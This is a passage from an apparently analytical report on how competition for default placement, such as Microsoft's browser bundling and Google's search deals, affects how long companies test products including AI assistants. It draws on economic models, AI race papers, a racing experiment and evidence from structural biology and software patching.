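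PC makers (OEMs) wanted Windows 98 early because it supported new hardware and could increase back-to-school and holiday sales. Maritz knew this, but wrote that shipping the two products together was "the only thing that makes sense even if OEMs suffer". When another executive asked whether Windows 98 would wait even if it missed the Christmas season, Maritz said yes.

Bundling therefore delayed Windows 98, while competition sped up work on the browser. The findings don't include the length of the delay. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 4.0 in late 1997 and Windows 98 in June 1998, so waiting for the browser to be finished can't directly explain the last several months before the Windows release. Fitting the browser into the operating system may have taken some of that time.

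Microsoft was less willing to hold back the browser. In summer 1997, some employees suggested charging for parts of Internet Explorer 4.0, which would have encouraged people to wait for Windows 98. Senior executives refused because charging would have slowed the browser's spread, and they were willing to lose Windows sales to gain browser users.

Microsoft also used a nearly finished product as leverage over Apple. In 1997, it threatened to cancel the next version of Office for the Mac, which Apple badly needed. The manager in charge wanted to release it promptly, but Gates asked whether Microsoft could hide its progress from Apple for a month. That August, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default on Macs, and Microsoft agreed to keep supplying Office. The bargaining over the release depended more on what Microsoft could get in return than on whether the product was ready.

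### What the appeals court upheld

In June 2001, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. But it reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, sent the question of illegal tying back to a lower court, and cancelled an order to split the company in two. The case later ended in a settlement.

The judges distinguished between making Internet Explorer attractive and blocking access to its rival, Navigator. Microsoft could give Internet Explorer away and even pay internet providers to use it. Most of its restrictions on PC makers were illegal because they reduced Navigator's use without improving Microsoft's product. The exception was a ban on replacing the whole Windows desktop with another screen at startup, which the judges considered a drastic change to Microsoft's copyrighted work. They also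 upheld liability for the exclusive contracts with internet providers because, although people could still download Navigator, Microsoft had closed off the cheapest ways to distribute it.

The judges treated the design of Windows the same way. Microsoft had mixed browser and operating system code in the same files, so deleting the browser's files would cripple Windows. It also left Internet Explorer out of the Windows 98 tool for removing programs. Microsoft gave no specific justification for either decision, and the judges ruled both illegal. Windows 98 also sometimes opened Internet Explorer for people who had chosen Navigator as their default. The judges did not hold Microsoft liable for this because it gave technical reasons that the government didn't rebut.

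Customers benefited from the race in some ways. In its reply to the 1999 findings, Microsoft pointed out that Jackson had credited Internet Explorer with pushing Netscape to improve Navigator. In the same finding, Jackson noted that bundling had made internet access cheaper. Competition for placement can improve products as well as put pressure on release dates.

### Did haste cause the security problems?

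Jackson found that mixing Internet Explorer into Windows had made computers less secure. A browser crash was more likely to bring down the whole system, and a virus that entered through the browser could more easily infect other parts of it. People who used Navigator on Windows 98 were exposed to Internet Explorer's flaws when Windows opened it against their wishes. People who never used the web still had the browser's code, and any bugs in it, on their computers. Jackson didn't estimate how many attacks resulted.

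Two large worm outbreaks in 2001 showed how default software could spread harm. In July, Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Windows 2000 Server installed that software by default, so some owners were running a web server without knowing it. In September, Nimda spread by e-mail, among other ways. Microsoft's e-mail programs used Internet Explorer's code to display messages, and a flaw in that code could let an infected attachment run when someone opened or previewed a message.

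In January 2002, Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. The next month, Microsoft stopped normal development of Windows while about 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. Microsoft had planned about a month for this work, but it took nearly two. Windows Server 2003, released the following year, no longer installed the web server by default.

Haste, bundling and the number of users could each explain the damage. The evidence for haste is that Microsoft found a lot to fix once it gave its engineers time to look. That suggests it had given security too little attention before, but not that competition had forced it to release products early. Windows 2000 came out much later than Microsoft had first planned, so a shortened schedule probably doesn't explain Code Red. Before Code Red and Nimda appeared, Microsoft had published fixes for the flaws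 they exploited. More testing could have prevented the flaws, but much of the damage happened because people hadn't installed the fixes.

Popularity clearly made Microsoft's products attractive targets, and a worm can spread faster when more computers share a flaw. But the most widely used product doesn't always suffer the worst attack. Apache, a free rival to Microsoft's web server, ran more than half of all websites in 2001, and Code Red did not affect it. This comparison doesn't rule out popularity as a major cause, because Apache's share is measured in websites rather than computers.

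Of the three causes, only default installation explains why people had vulnerable software they had never asked for. Microsoft left the web server off in its next server product, which also suggests that it saw the default as part of the problem. The evidence that bundling and reach increased the damage is better than the evidence that competition shortened testing.

### How Google's search contracts fit together

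Google built its position in mobile search from several agreements, and each covered a gap that the others left:

1. Android is free, but a phone maker that wants the Play Store has to sign a separate licence. That licence required the maker to preinstall Google's search and browser apps and put a Google search box on the home screen.
2. Phone makers also agreed not to sell devices with non-standard versions of Android, according to AEI's *What's Behind the Antitrust Ruling Against Google*. This made it hard to develop an alternative on a few models while keeping the Play Store on the rest.
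3. Phone makers that had signed the licence could also get a revenue share, on condition that they didn't preinstall rival search engines.
4. Google made revenue-share deals with wireless carriers such as AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, and with browser developers such as Mozilla and Opera. Otherwise, a carrier could have put another search engine on the phones it sold.
5. Apple uses its own operating system and doesn't need the Play Store, so Google paid it to be the default in the Safari browser.

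The Android licence guaranteed that Google would be on a phone but allowed a rival next to it. The revenue share gave the phone maker a reason to leave the rival out. Phone makers needed the Play Store much as PC makers had needed Windows, because few people would buy a phone without the apps they wanted. Google had no such product to withhold from Apple, so it had to rely on money and the quality of its search engine.

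Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Google LLC*. A slide shown at the trial in October 2023 put the total at $26.3 billion, according to Laptop Mag's *$26.3 Billion*. Apple was by far the largest partner. It received about $20 billion in 2022, which was 36 percent of Google's income from searches in Safari.

These payments made Google the default at the access points where about half of all American searches began. Many of those searches would have gone to Google anyway, so the payments bought only the ones that would have moved to a rival. Desktop estimates by Allcott and colleagues give a rough idea of what Google got for its money. Google handles 89 of every 100 searches and would lose about 39 of them if Bing became the default everywhere. At the rate it paid Apple, preventing that loss would cost Google the income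 from about 32 searches.

By this estimate, Google pays out most of what the default is worth and still profits. But iPhones may not follow the desktop pattern. In 2020, Google staff estimated that the company would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on Apple devices if it lost the default there. If they were right, the default was much more profitable for Google than the desktop pattern suggests.

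### Why the leader can pay the most

A company that controls distribution, such as Apple, could build its own search engine, let customers choose one, or sell the default position. Building one would cost billions of dollars and might produce a worse product. Letting customers choose would bring in little money if Google no longer had to pay for the position. Selling the default provides income at almost no cost, as long as customers like the product. Google is a safe buyer because most people would pick it anyway.

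Google can also usually outbid its rivals. Suppose 39 searches out of every 100 go to whichever company has the default. If Google earns 10 cents from each of those searches and Microsoft earns 6 cents, the default is worth $3.90 to Google and $2.34 to Microsoft. A larger search engine tends to earn more per search because it attracts more advertisers and has more data for choosing which ads to show.

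Google has another reason to bid high: losing the default could strengthen a competitor and lower Google's advertising prices everywhere. A slide in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes the court's finding that Google had profitably raised text ad prices well above the competitive level. A rival that won the default would gain the extra searches but not those monopoly profits.

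A smaller company might still bid more than its immediate income would justify, because additional searches would help it improve. But it would have to lose money for years while customers put up with a weaker product. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to make Bing the default. His testimony supports the view that quality mattered, and suggests that a new company can't rely on money to win default placement.

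### The 2024 ruling and Google's defence

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. Google handled 89.2 percent of all searches and 94.9 percent of mobile searches. Bing had 5.5 percent overall and 1.3 percent on mobile, according to iClarified's *Judge Rules Google Illegally Monopolized Search Market* (2024).

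Google argued that its partners and their customers chose its search engine because it was better. Mehta agreed that Google was widely seen as the best search engine in the United States, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. But he found that defaults mattered, and noted that Bing had an 80 percent share on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. That figure probably overstates the effect of the default, since many people who prefer Google never use Edge.

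Quality and defaults can both matter. Google's quality explains why Apple would want it as the default, but not why Google needed contracts that kept other search engines off phones. One answer is that companies compete for the whole default position instead of sharing it, and that high payments show how hard they are competing. Mehta was not persuaded, because he saw no "fluid market shares, lost business, or new entrants" that would indicate real competition.

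Mehta also found that Google's text ads had become worse for advertisers, who got less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of loose keyword matching. Secure placement gives a company less reason to hurry, but it may also give it less reason to look after its customers. In a separate judgment in 2025, Mehta limited Google's contracts.

### Launch timing in the two races

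Microsoft in browsers and Google in mobile search each had a product that device makers needed, and used it to win placement for another product. They paid partners they couldn't control this way. Both companies also affected whether or when others launched products. Microsoft delayed Netscape's Windows 95 browser by withholding an interface. Google's payments gave Apple a reason not to launch a search engine, because Apple would have had to give up billions of dollars a year.

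The browser and mobile search races differed mainly in whether the company using distribution to compete had a good product at the start. Microsoft had a powerful distribution channel but a weak browser, and Netscape was gaining users every month. Microsoft had to build a better browser quickly, get it onto the Windows 95 disks and then deliver features to AOL on time. Google had the leading search engine before smartphones became common. It needed to sign or renew contracts before new phones shipped, but it didn't need to finish a new product for each one.

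Microsoft also slowed down once it had won the browser race. It released four main versions of Internet Explorer between July 1995 and late 1997, but took more than five years to release version 7 after version 6 came out in August 2001. With no serious rival, Microsoft could wait, and it could stop work on Windows for two months in 2002 without much fear of losing its place on new PCs. Other things also delayed version 7, including the security work and trouble with the next version of Windows.

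In 1995, Microsoft had to get its browser onto the disks for PC makers because reaching people afterwards was slow and expensive. A company that controls a phone's operating system now has less need to finish an assistant before the phone goes on sale, because it can add the assistant through an update a few months later. It might still hurry if customers are settling on a rival's product in the meantime.

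## When does a contest for placement make a company launch earlier?

A company has a reason to launch earlier when the placement it would lose by waiting another week matters more to it than the failures it would prevent by using that week for testing. Distribution leverage affects both sides of that comparison. A company that might lose a default to a rival has more reason to hurry. One that controls the channel can usually wait without losing its placement, and may want to, because a fault in a default product reaches more people.

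### A small model of testing time

Suppose a company has a nearly finished assistant and must decide how many weeks, t, to test it. It wants to maximise:

V(1 − λt) − L·h·e^(−kt)

- V is the value of the placement.
- λ is the chance of losing the placement with each week of waiting.
- L is what a serious failure would cost the company.
- h is the chance of such a failure if the company does no testing.
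- k is the rate at which testing reduces that chance.

Each week of waiting costs λV. Testing reduces the expected cost of failure at a rate of k·h·L·e^(−kt) a week, which shrinks over time because there is less risk left to remove. The company does best to stop testing when the two are equal, which gives:

t* = (1/k) · ln(k·h·L / (λ·V))

If λV is larger than k·h·L, the formula gives a negative number, and the company does best to launch without testing.

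All the numbers in this example are invented. Let V be $2 billion, L $1 billion, h 0.5 and k 0.2, which means testing halves the chance of failure about every three and a half weeks. If λ is 1 percent, waiting costs $20 million a week. Testing saves $100 million a week at first, and this falls to $20 million after about eight weeks.

| Situation | λ | L | Testing time | Chance of failure at launch | Expected cost of failure |
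|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure channel owner | 0.2% | $1bn | 16.1 weeks | 2% | $20m |
| Mild contest | 1% | $1bn | 8.0 weeks | 10% | $100m |
| Close contest | 4% | $1bn | 1.1 weeks | 40% | $400m |
| Close contest, more people exposed | 4% | $2bn | 4.6 weeks | 20% | $400m |

Distribution leverage can therefore lengthen or shorten testing. The channel owner, whose placement is secure, tests about fifteen weeks longer than the company in a close contest, even though the placement is worth the same to both. If default placement doubles the cost of a failure by exposing more people to it, the company in the close contest tests about three and a half weeks longer than it otherwise would.

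A channel with more users probably raises both V and L. If both double, the testing time stays the same, so the number of users may matter less than how secure the placement is. An exclusive contract could make companies hurry before a partner awards it and let the winner take more time afterwards, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

A company can test for less time and still launch more safely if its tools improve. In the mild contest, if better tools double k, testing falls from 8 weeks to 5.8 and the chance of failure falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. In the close contest, the same improvement makes the company test for longer, because each week of testing is now worth more.

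λ is the hardest number to estimate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) offers a rough guide. It tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by editing one line of code. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks, or about 5.6 percent a week. If a finished model lost value that quickly while it waited for release, the company in the example wouldn't test at all.

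That probably overstates how much a company loses by waiting. The marketplace grew so fast that the typical leading model still on sale after a year was earning nearly as much as before, despite its smaller share. The loss of share also varied by use. Models for role-play took about seven months to lose half their share, and those for translation lost none. Even so, competition on quality alone seems able to create strong time pressure.

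Companies act on their estimate of λ. Managers who think it is 4 percent when it is 1 percent would cut about seven weeks of testing to avoid a threat a quarter as large as they believe.

### What a fixed deadline changes

When a phone is released once a year, a company that waits to launch takes one large loss instead of losing money steadily. Suppose the company in the example loses nothing by waiting until the phone's software is final, but loses $200 million, a tenth of the placement's value, if it misses that date.

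If developers finish the assistant 20 weeks before the deadline, the company can test it for all 20 weeks. If they finish six weeks before, the company launches with a 15 percent chance of failure, because the expected cost of failure, $151 million, is less than the cost of missing the deadline. If they finish three weeks before, the expected cost of failure is $274 million, so the company does better to miss the deadline. The company needs at least 4.6 weeks of testing to make the launch worthwhile.

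A deadline can therefore leave a long or very short time for testing, depending on how well development goes. Each week that development runs late leaves one week less for testing, until the company gives up on the date.

The decision depends heavily on the cost of missing the date. If that cost were $1 billion, the company would launch without any testing, since an untested product has an expected failure cost of only $500 million. If the company could add the assistant in an update a month after the phone went on sale, missing the date might cost very little.

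### When other people bear the harm

So far, L has included only what a failure costs the company, such as refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose a failure also does $4 billion of harm to users and others, for which the company pays nothing.

If the company had to pay for all $5 billion of harm, it would test for eight weeks longer, whatever λ is, as long as it was already doing some testing. Testing would rise from 8 weeks to 16 in the mild contest and from 1 week to 9 in the close one. Without that liability, closer competition raises the expected harm to others from $400 million in the mild contest to $1.6 billion in the close one.

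Liability also determines whether a company tests for longer before a wider launch. If default placement doubles both the company's losses and everyone else's, the company tests for longer and the expected harm to others stays at $1.6 billion. If the company's own losses don't rise, it has no reason to test for longer, and the expected harm to others doubles.

Companies receive only part of the benefits of launching. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a monopolist chooses the best launch date for society only if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefits. For example, if users gain as much from a safe assistant as the company earns in profit, the company should pay for half of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would launch too late.

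A contest for placement breaks this balance, because much of what one company gains by launching first is what its rival loses. Users would have an assistant behind the button whichever company won the placement.

### Pre-emption games

The small model treats λ as fixed, but the risk of losing a placement depends on when rivals launch, and that depends on what they expect the company to do. Economists study this as a pre-emption game, in which each player has a reason to move just before the other.

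The standard analysis is *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). In its model, two companies decide when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. The first to adopt has an advantage until the other follows, and each can see and respond to the other's move.

Suppose both companies would like to adopt in week 20. Each could do better by moving in week 19, so the other considers week 18, and so on. The threat of pre-emption pushes the date earlier until leading is worth no more than following. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this result holds for two companies but not in general for larger groups.

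They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both companies can wait and adopt late. For assistants, the gain from a surprise launch should be small if a rival can respond quickly and users can easily reassign a button. It should be larger if the first company gets an exclusive contract or users build up a history they don't want to lose.

A clear leader may also face less pressure to launch early. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up, unless they can leapfrog the leader. A channel owner with a secure default might discourage rivals in the same way. A new type of assistant that people will go out of their way to install could restart the race.

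*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this theory to AI. In the paper, quality improves with development time, and the first company to launch gets more than half of the market because users and developers become locked in. The larger that share, the earlier the company launches.

A contest for placement can make a company launch much earlier. In an invented example, an assistant closes about 10 percent of its remaining quality gap each week, while delay reduces its value by 1 percent a week. With no rival, a company would launch in week 24. With a rival, Qi's formulas give a first launch in about week 10 if the first to launch gets 55 percent of the market, week 7 if it gets 60 percent, and week 2 if it gets 80 percent.

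Qi concludes that both companies launch on the early date. But Qi assumes in the formulas that once the second company can no longer be first, it would do better to wait until week 24. The model is therefore better at explaining why one company hurries than why both do.

Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period would make products worse, because companies would declare them finished sooner and could not improve them during the wait. This result depends on development stopping completely. A waiting period might help if testers used it to find faults and the company could fix them. In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard avoids the problem because companies can launch only when the product is good enough.

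### Launching now or testing first

Choi and colleagues' model most closely matches the question of placement and testing. In it, each of two companies can launch now or spend the first of two periods testing. A company that launches now finds out whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. If the product is safe and the rival enters later, the first company keeps more than half of the market.

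Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the market for a safe product is worth $1 billion in each period and a failure in the whole market costs $1 billion. There is a 55 percent chance that the products are unsafe. They share the same flaws, and testing always finds them. If both companies launch now, each can expect to earn $175 million. If both test first, each can expect $225 million. The other outcomes depend on the first company's advantage:

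| Market share kept by the first to launch | Launch now while rival tests | Test while rival launches now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $170m | $180m | Both test |
| 70% | $215m | $135m | Both test, or both launch |
| 80% | $260m | $90m | Both launch |

At 80 percent, each company does better by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch even though both would earn more if they both tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 70 percent, each company does best to copy the other. Both will test if each trusts the other to test, but a rumour of an early launch could make both launch early. At 60 percent, neither has a reason to skip testing.

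Competition can also make companies wait too long. If testing often misses flaws and the products are similar, a company can learn more by watching its rival's launch. Each may then wait for the other to launch first. This becomes less likely as testing improves, because there is less to learn from the rival.

Choi and colleagues attribute the advantage of launching first to user data, switching costs and the growing capabilities of the leading developer's own AI tools. In their model, either company can gain this advantage. But a company that owns a distribution channel may keep most of its advantage even if it launches second, which would give it much less reason to skip testing. A rival without a channel may need to launch first to get any advantage.

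*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) models distribution more directly. It describes a market in which developers make models, platforms choose which ones to offer, and users choose a platform. It is less informative about timing because it examines which models the platforms adopt rather than how long anyone tests them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies safety spending when a developer supplies a model to competing companies that build products on it. Competition between those companies gives them a reason to compete on safety, but it also reduces their profits and therefore the money they can invest. Stronger competition can reduce total safety investment by the developer and the companies. Phone makers that compete hard might demand a safer assistant from their supplier, or be less able to pay for one.

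### Models of the AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider a more extreme contest, in which several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

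A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e·n), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Other formulas apply when teams know their own capability or everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

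| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity increases the danger, and having more teams usually does too. The danger falls as µ rises, because cutting safety then does less to change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no particular reason to take extra risks to catch up.

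When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the safety level from 0.1 to 0.8. Similarly, in the small model, a company with a secure placement can test for longer.

This model only partly resembles a contest for placement, though. The winner of a default doesn't get the whole market, as ChatGPT's growth without one shows. A faulty assistant usually doesn't destroy its rivals, and it may lose customers to them, which gives a company a commercial reason for care that the teams in the model lack. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to each other over time.

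*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can keep adjusting their speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both companies risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

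In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite. A company that learns it is behind may make a desperate attempt to catch up, but seeing what a rival is doing now can make it safer to hold back. If two companies would both prefer to test an assistant for longer, seeing each other's progress might help them do so. But companies launching assistants share less of the risk than the companies in this model, where one disaster ends both companies' profits.

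More competitors may push companies to launch earlier. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how companies racing to build artificial general intelligence divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the industry among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. If the same applied to assistants, opening a distribution channel to more rivals could lead companies to spend less time on testing, even if it gave users more choice.

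*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate how much companies speed up because they want to win from how much they speed up because they don't count harm to others. In the main example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months. The contest explains most of the difference in speed.

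Because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model match an assumed racing speed, the result is not independent evidence that competition has a large effect. The model is more useful for showing why one company's restraint achieves little. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

### An experiment on racing

People in a race don't always behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with online participants who played companies. Their main analysis covers 172 pairs.

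In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the points equally.

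A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose all their earnings from the game, but losers faced no such risk. In one version, the chance of this loss was 60 percent if all of the winner's moves had been unsafe and 30 percent if half had been. The other versions had maximum risks of 10 and 90 percent.

About 56 percent of moves were unsafe both in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and in the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't. In a version they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 64 percent of moves were unsafe.

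The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk made no difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes just one unsafe move wins the whole prize and adds little risk in either version, so they can expect about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 if it is 90 percent.

The researchers also looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, and found that people were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. In the most detailed version of the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80 percent higher after a rival's unsafe move, for a player who had just played safe. But the estimate fell by more than half, and became statistically uncertain, in another analysis that allowed some pairs to be generally less safe than others. Some of the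 apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move when both players had just played safe, but this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to make another.

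The experiment can show that people respond to a rival's behaviour in a simple race, even when taking risks could cost them their earnings. It can't show how much competition increases risk-taking, because everyone had a rival. The researchers assigned the level of risk but not the rival's moves, so they also can't be sure that those moves caused the response.

It is even weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in companies. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and nobody else suffered if they took a risk. A company's launch decision involves lawyers, engineers and managers, who may stop a bad idea or talk each other into it. The company can also lose customers for years after a failure, and it has more options than a safe or an unsafe move.

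The game had no channel owner either. Both players started in equal positions, and neither had a placement it could keep while it waited. A closer test would give one player a secure share of the prize and measure whether that player made fewer unsafe moves. The nearest equivalent with real companies would compare how long channel owners and their rivals test similar assistants after a competitor launches.

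## What do other industries show about competition and testing?

Racing to be first can make people work faster and less carefully. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to publish the shapes of proteins. In software, competition can push companies to release products earlier, but it can also make them fix known flaws faster. In the United States, drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the difference rests on a small number of drugs and the regulator disputed it.

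These industries provide more data on competition and testing than AI assistants do. Companies have launched only a few assistants, and they seldom reveal how long they tested them or which tests they skipped.

### The race to publish protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. To work out a structure, a scientist typically grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on these steps can improve the result. The archive scores each structure's quality, for example by how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the model fits data the scientist left out when fitting it.

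Scientists have a reason to hurry because the first team gets more credit. A team that comes second is nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper receives 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

Hill and Stein couldn't observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated how important each protein looked in advance. They used facts such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this score with proteins at the 10th, using 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry labs. About 6 percent of the lower-scoring proteins were in a late-stage race between teams, and the share was about 60 percent higher for the higher-scoring ones. Labs finished the higher-scoring proteins sooner, but produced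 worse structures for them.

Adjusting for protein size, in case promising proteins are harder to work on, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10 percent. Individual senior scientists also did worse work on their more promising proteins than on their others, so the result doesn't just reflect careless scientists choosing important topics.

A comparison with structural genomics groups tests this explanation more directly. These groups receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other labs, so they have less reason to fear that a rival will publish first. If promising proteins are harder to work on, both kinds of lab should do worse on them. Hill and Stein therefore measured how the quality of the work changed as proteins became more promising, and subtracted the change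 in the structural genomics groups from the change in the other labs. The two kinds of lab did about equally good work on the least promising proteins, but the other labs fell further behind as the proteins became more promising.

Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical uses, and they are slightly less complex. The researchers then surveyed 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. They randomly told some that a rival team was probably doing similar work and others that this was unlikely.

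| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and less promising proteins, ordinary labs | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| Same, minus the pattern in structural genomics groups | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival likely and rival unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

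If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations would take an average structure down to about the 34th percentile.

That estimate could be too high or too low. Structural genomics groups list about eight people per structure, compared with fewer than five at other labs. If the extra staff helped most with difficult proteins, the comparison would overstate the effect of competition. But these groups still publish some papers and may care somewhat about being first, which would make the comparison understate the effect. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate.

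The figures for time are weaker. The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data but not when it began growing crystals, which can be the longest step. Structural genomics groups also finished about a year sooner than other labs on average, largely because they often don't write a paper. Their structures were still better, so a shorter project isn't necessarily a less careful one.

The survey supports the same conclusion. Scientists who expected a rival planned to finish in about a third less time but to drop few checks. The reduction was somewhat larger, between 5 and 10 percent, for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. Perhaps they expected to save most of the time elsewhere, or didn't like to admit that they would skip checks. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers, in fields from ecology to optics, found that competition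 shortened planned projects in every field and reduced planned checks in most.

Lower quality had practical consequences. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary labs were less detailed than one guideline recommends for drug design. Other scientists eventually made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including some that scientists may have had other reasons to solve again.

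Structural biologists once had an informal custom that if a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually didn't compete to work out the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. A phone maker could create a similar situation by promising a placement to one unfinished assistant. Its developer could then test it without fear of losing the placement, but would also have less reason to finish.

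### Selling software first and fixing it later

A carmaker that finds a fault may have to repair a million cars, while a software company can write one patch and copy it to every customer at almost no cost. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modeled how this affects release dates. In their model, a company has a reason to release a product early with more bugs and fix it once the market is larger, because the cost of a patch is mostly fixed.

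The ability to patch therefore reduces the losses a company risks by releasing early. In the mild contest from the earlier testing-time example, halving the company's losses from a failure would cut testing from 8 weeks to 4.6 and raise the chance of a failure at launch from 10 percent to 20 percent. The expected harm to everyone else would stay the same if quick repairs also halved the harm they suffer from each failure, but it would double if the repairs protected only the company.

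Releasing a product with bugs isn't always bad for customers, because they get to use it sooner. In the model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competing company and found that the company with the more valuable product always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. That company releases its product with more bugs but spends more on patches afterwards.

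These results come from a model. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) provides evidence from real companies about what happens after release. A single security flaw can affect products from several companies, for example because they share code. The number of companies varies from flaw to flaw, so the researchers could examine whether a company patches faster when more rivals have the same flaw. They found that competition affected the time to patch, as did companies in other markets that shared the flaw.

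The comparison has weaknesses. A flaw that affects many companies may also be more serious or better known, either of which could speed up repairs. Time to patch also doesn't measure how many flaws a product had when it went on sale.

Competition can speed up both releases and repairs because companies face different pressures at each stage. Before release, a company that keeps testing may lose customers to rivals, and those customers can't easily see which bugs the extra testing would remove. Once a flaw is public, customers can compare how quickly each company fixes it, and attackers may start exploiting it. Patches from companies in other markets can add to this pressure by drawing attention to the same flaw. A company that patches quickly may therefore have tested very little before launch, perhaps because it was confident it could fix problems later.

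Competition may not speed up repairs in every market. In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) studied patches for web browsers, which are free and make money from advertising. An earlier version of the study, covering 2009 to 2018, linked a more concentrated market to faster patches, possibly because a browser company with more users has more advertising income to protect. Browsers may be a closer match for free assistants than paid software is.

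In a model by Arora, Telang and Hao (2008), companies typically take longer to release patches than would be best for society. Organisations such as CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, can press companies to act sooner by limiting how long they keep a flaw secret. Such a deadline speeds up the repair of a known flaw, whereas a launch deadline can lead a company to release a product before anyone has found the flaw.

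### Drug approvals just before a deadline

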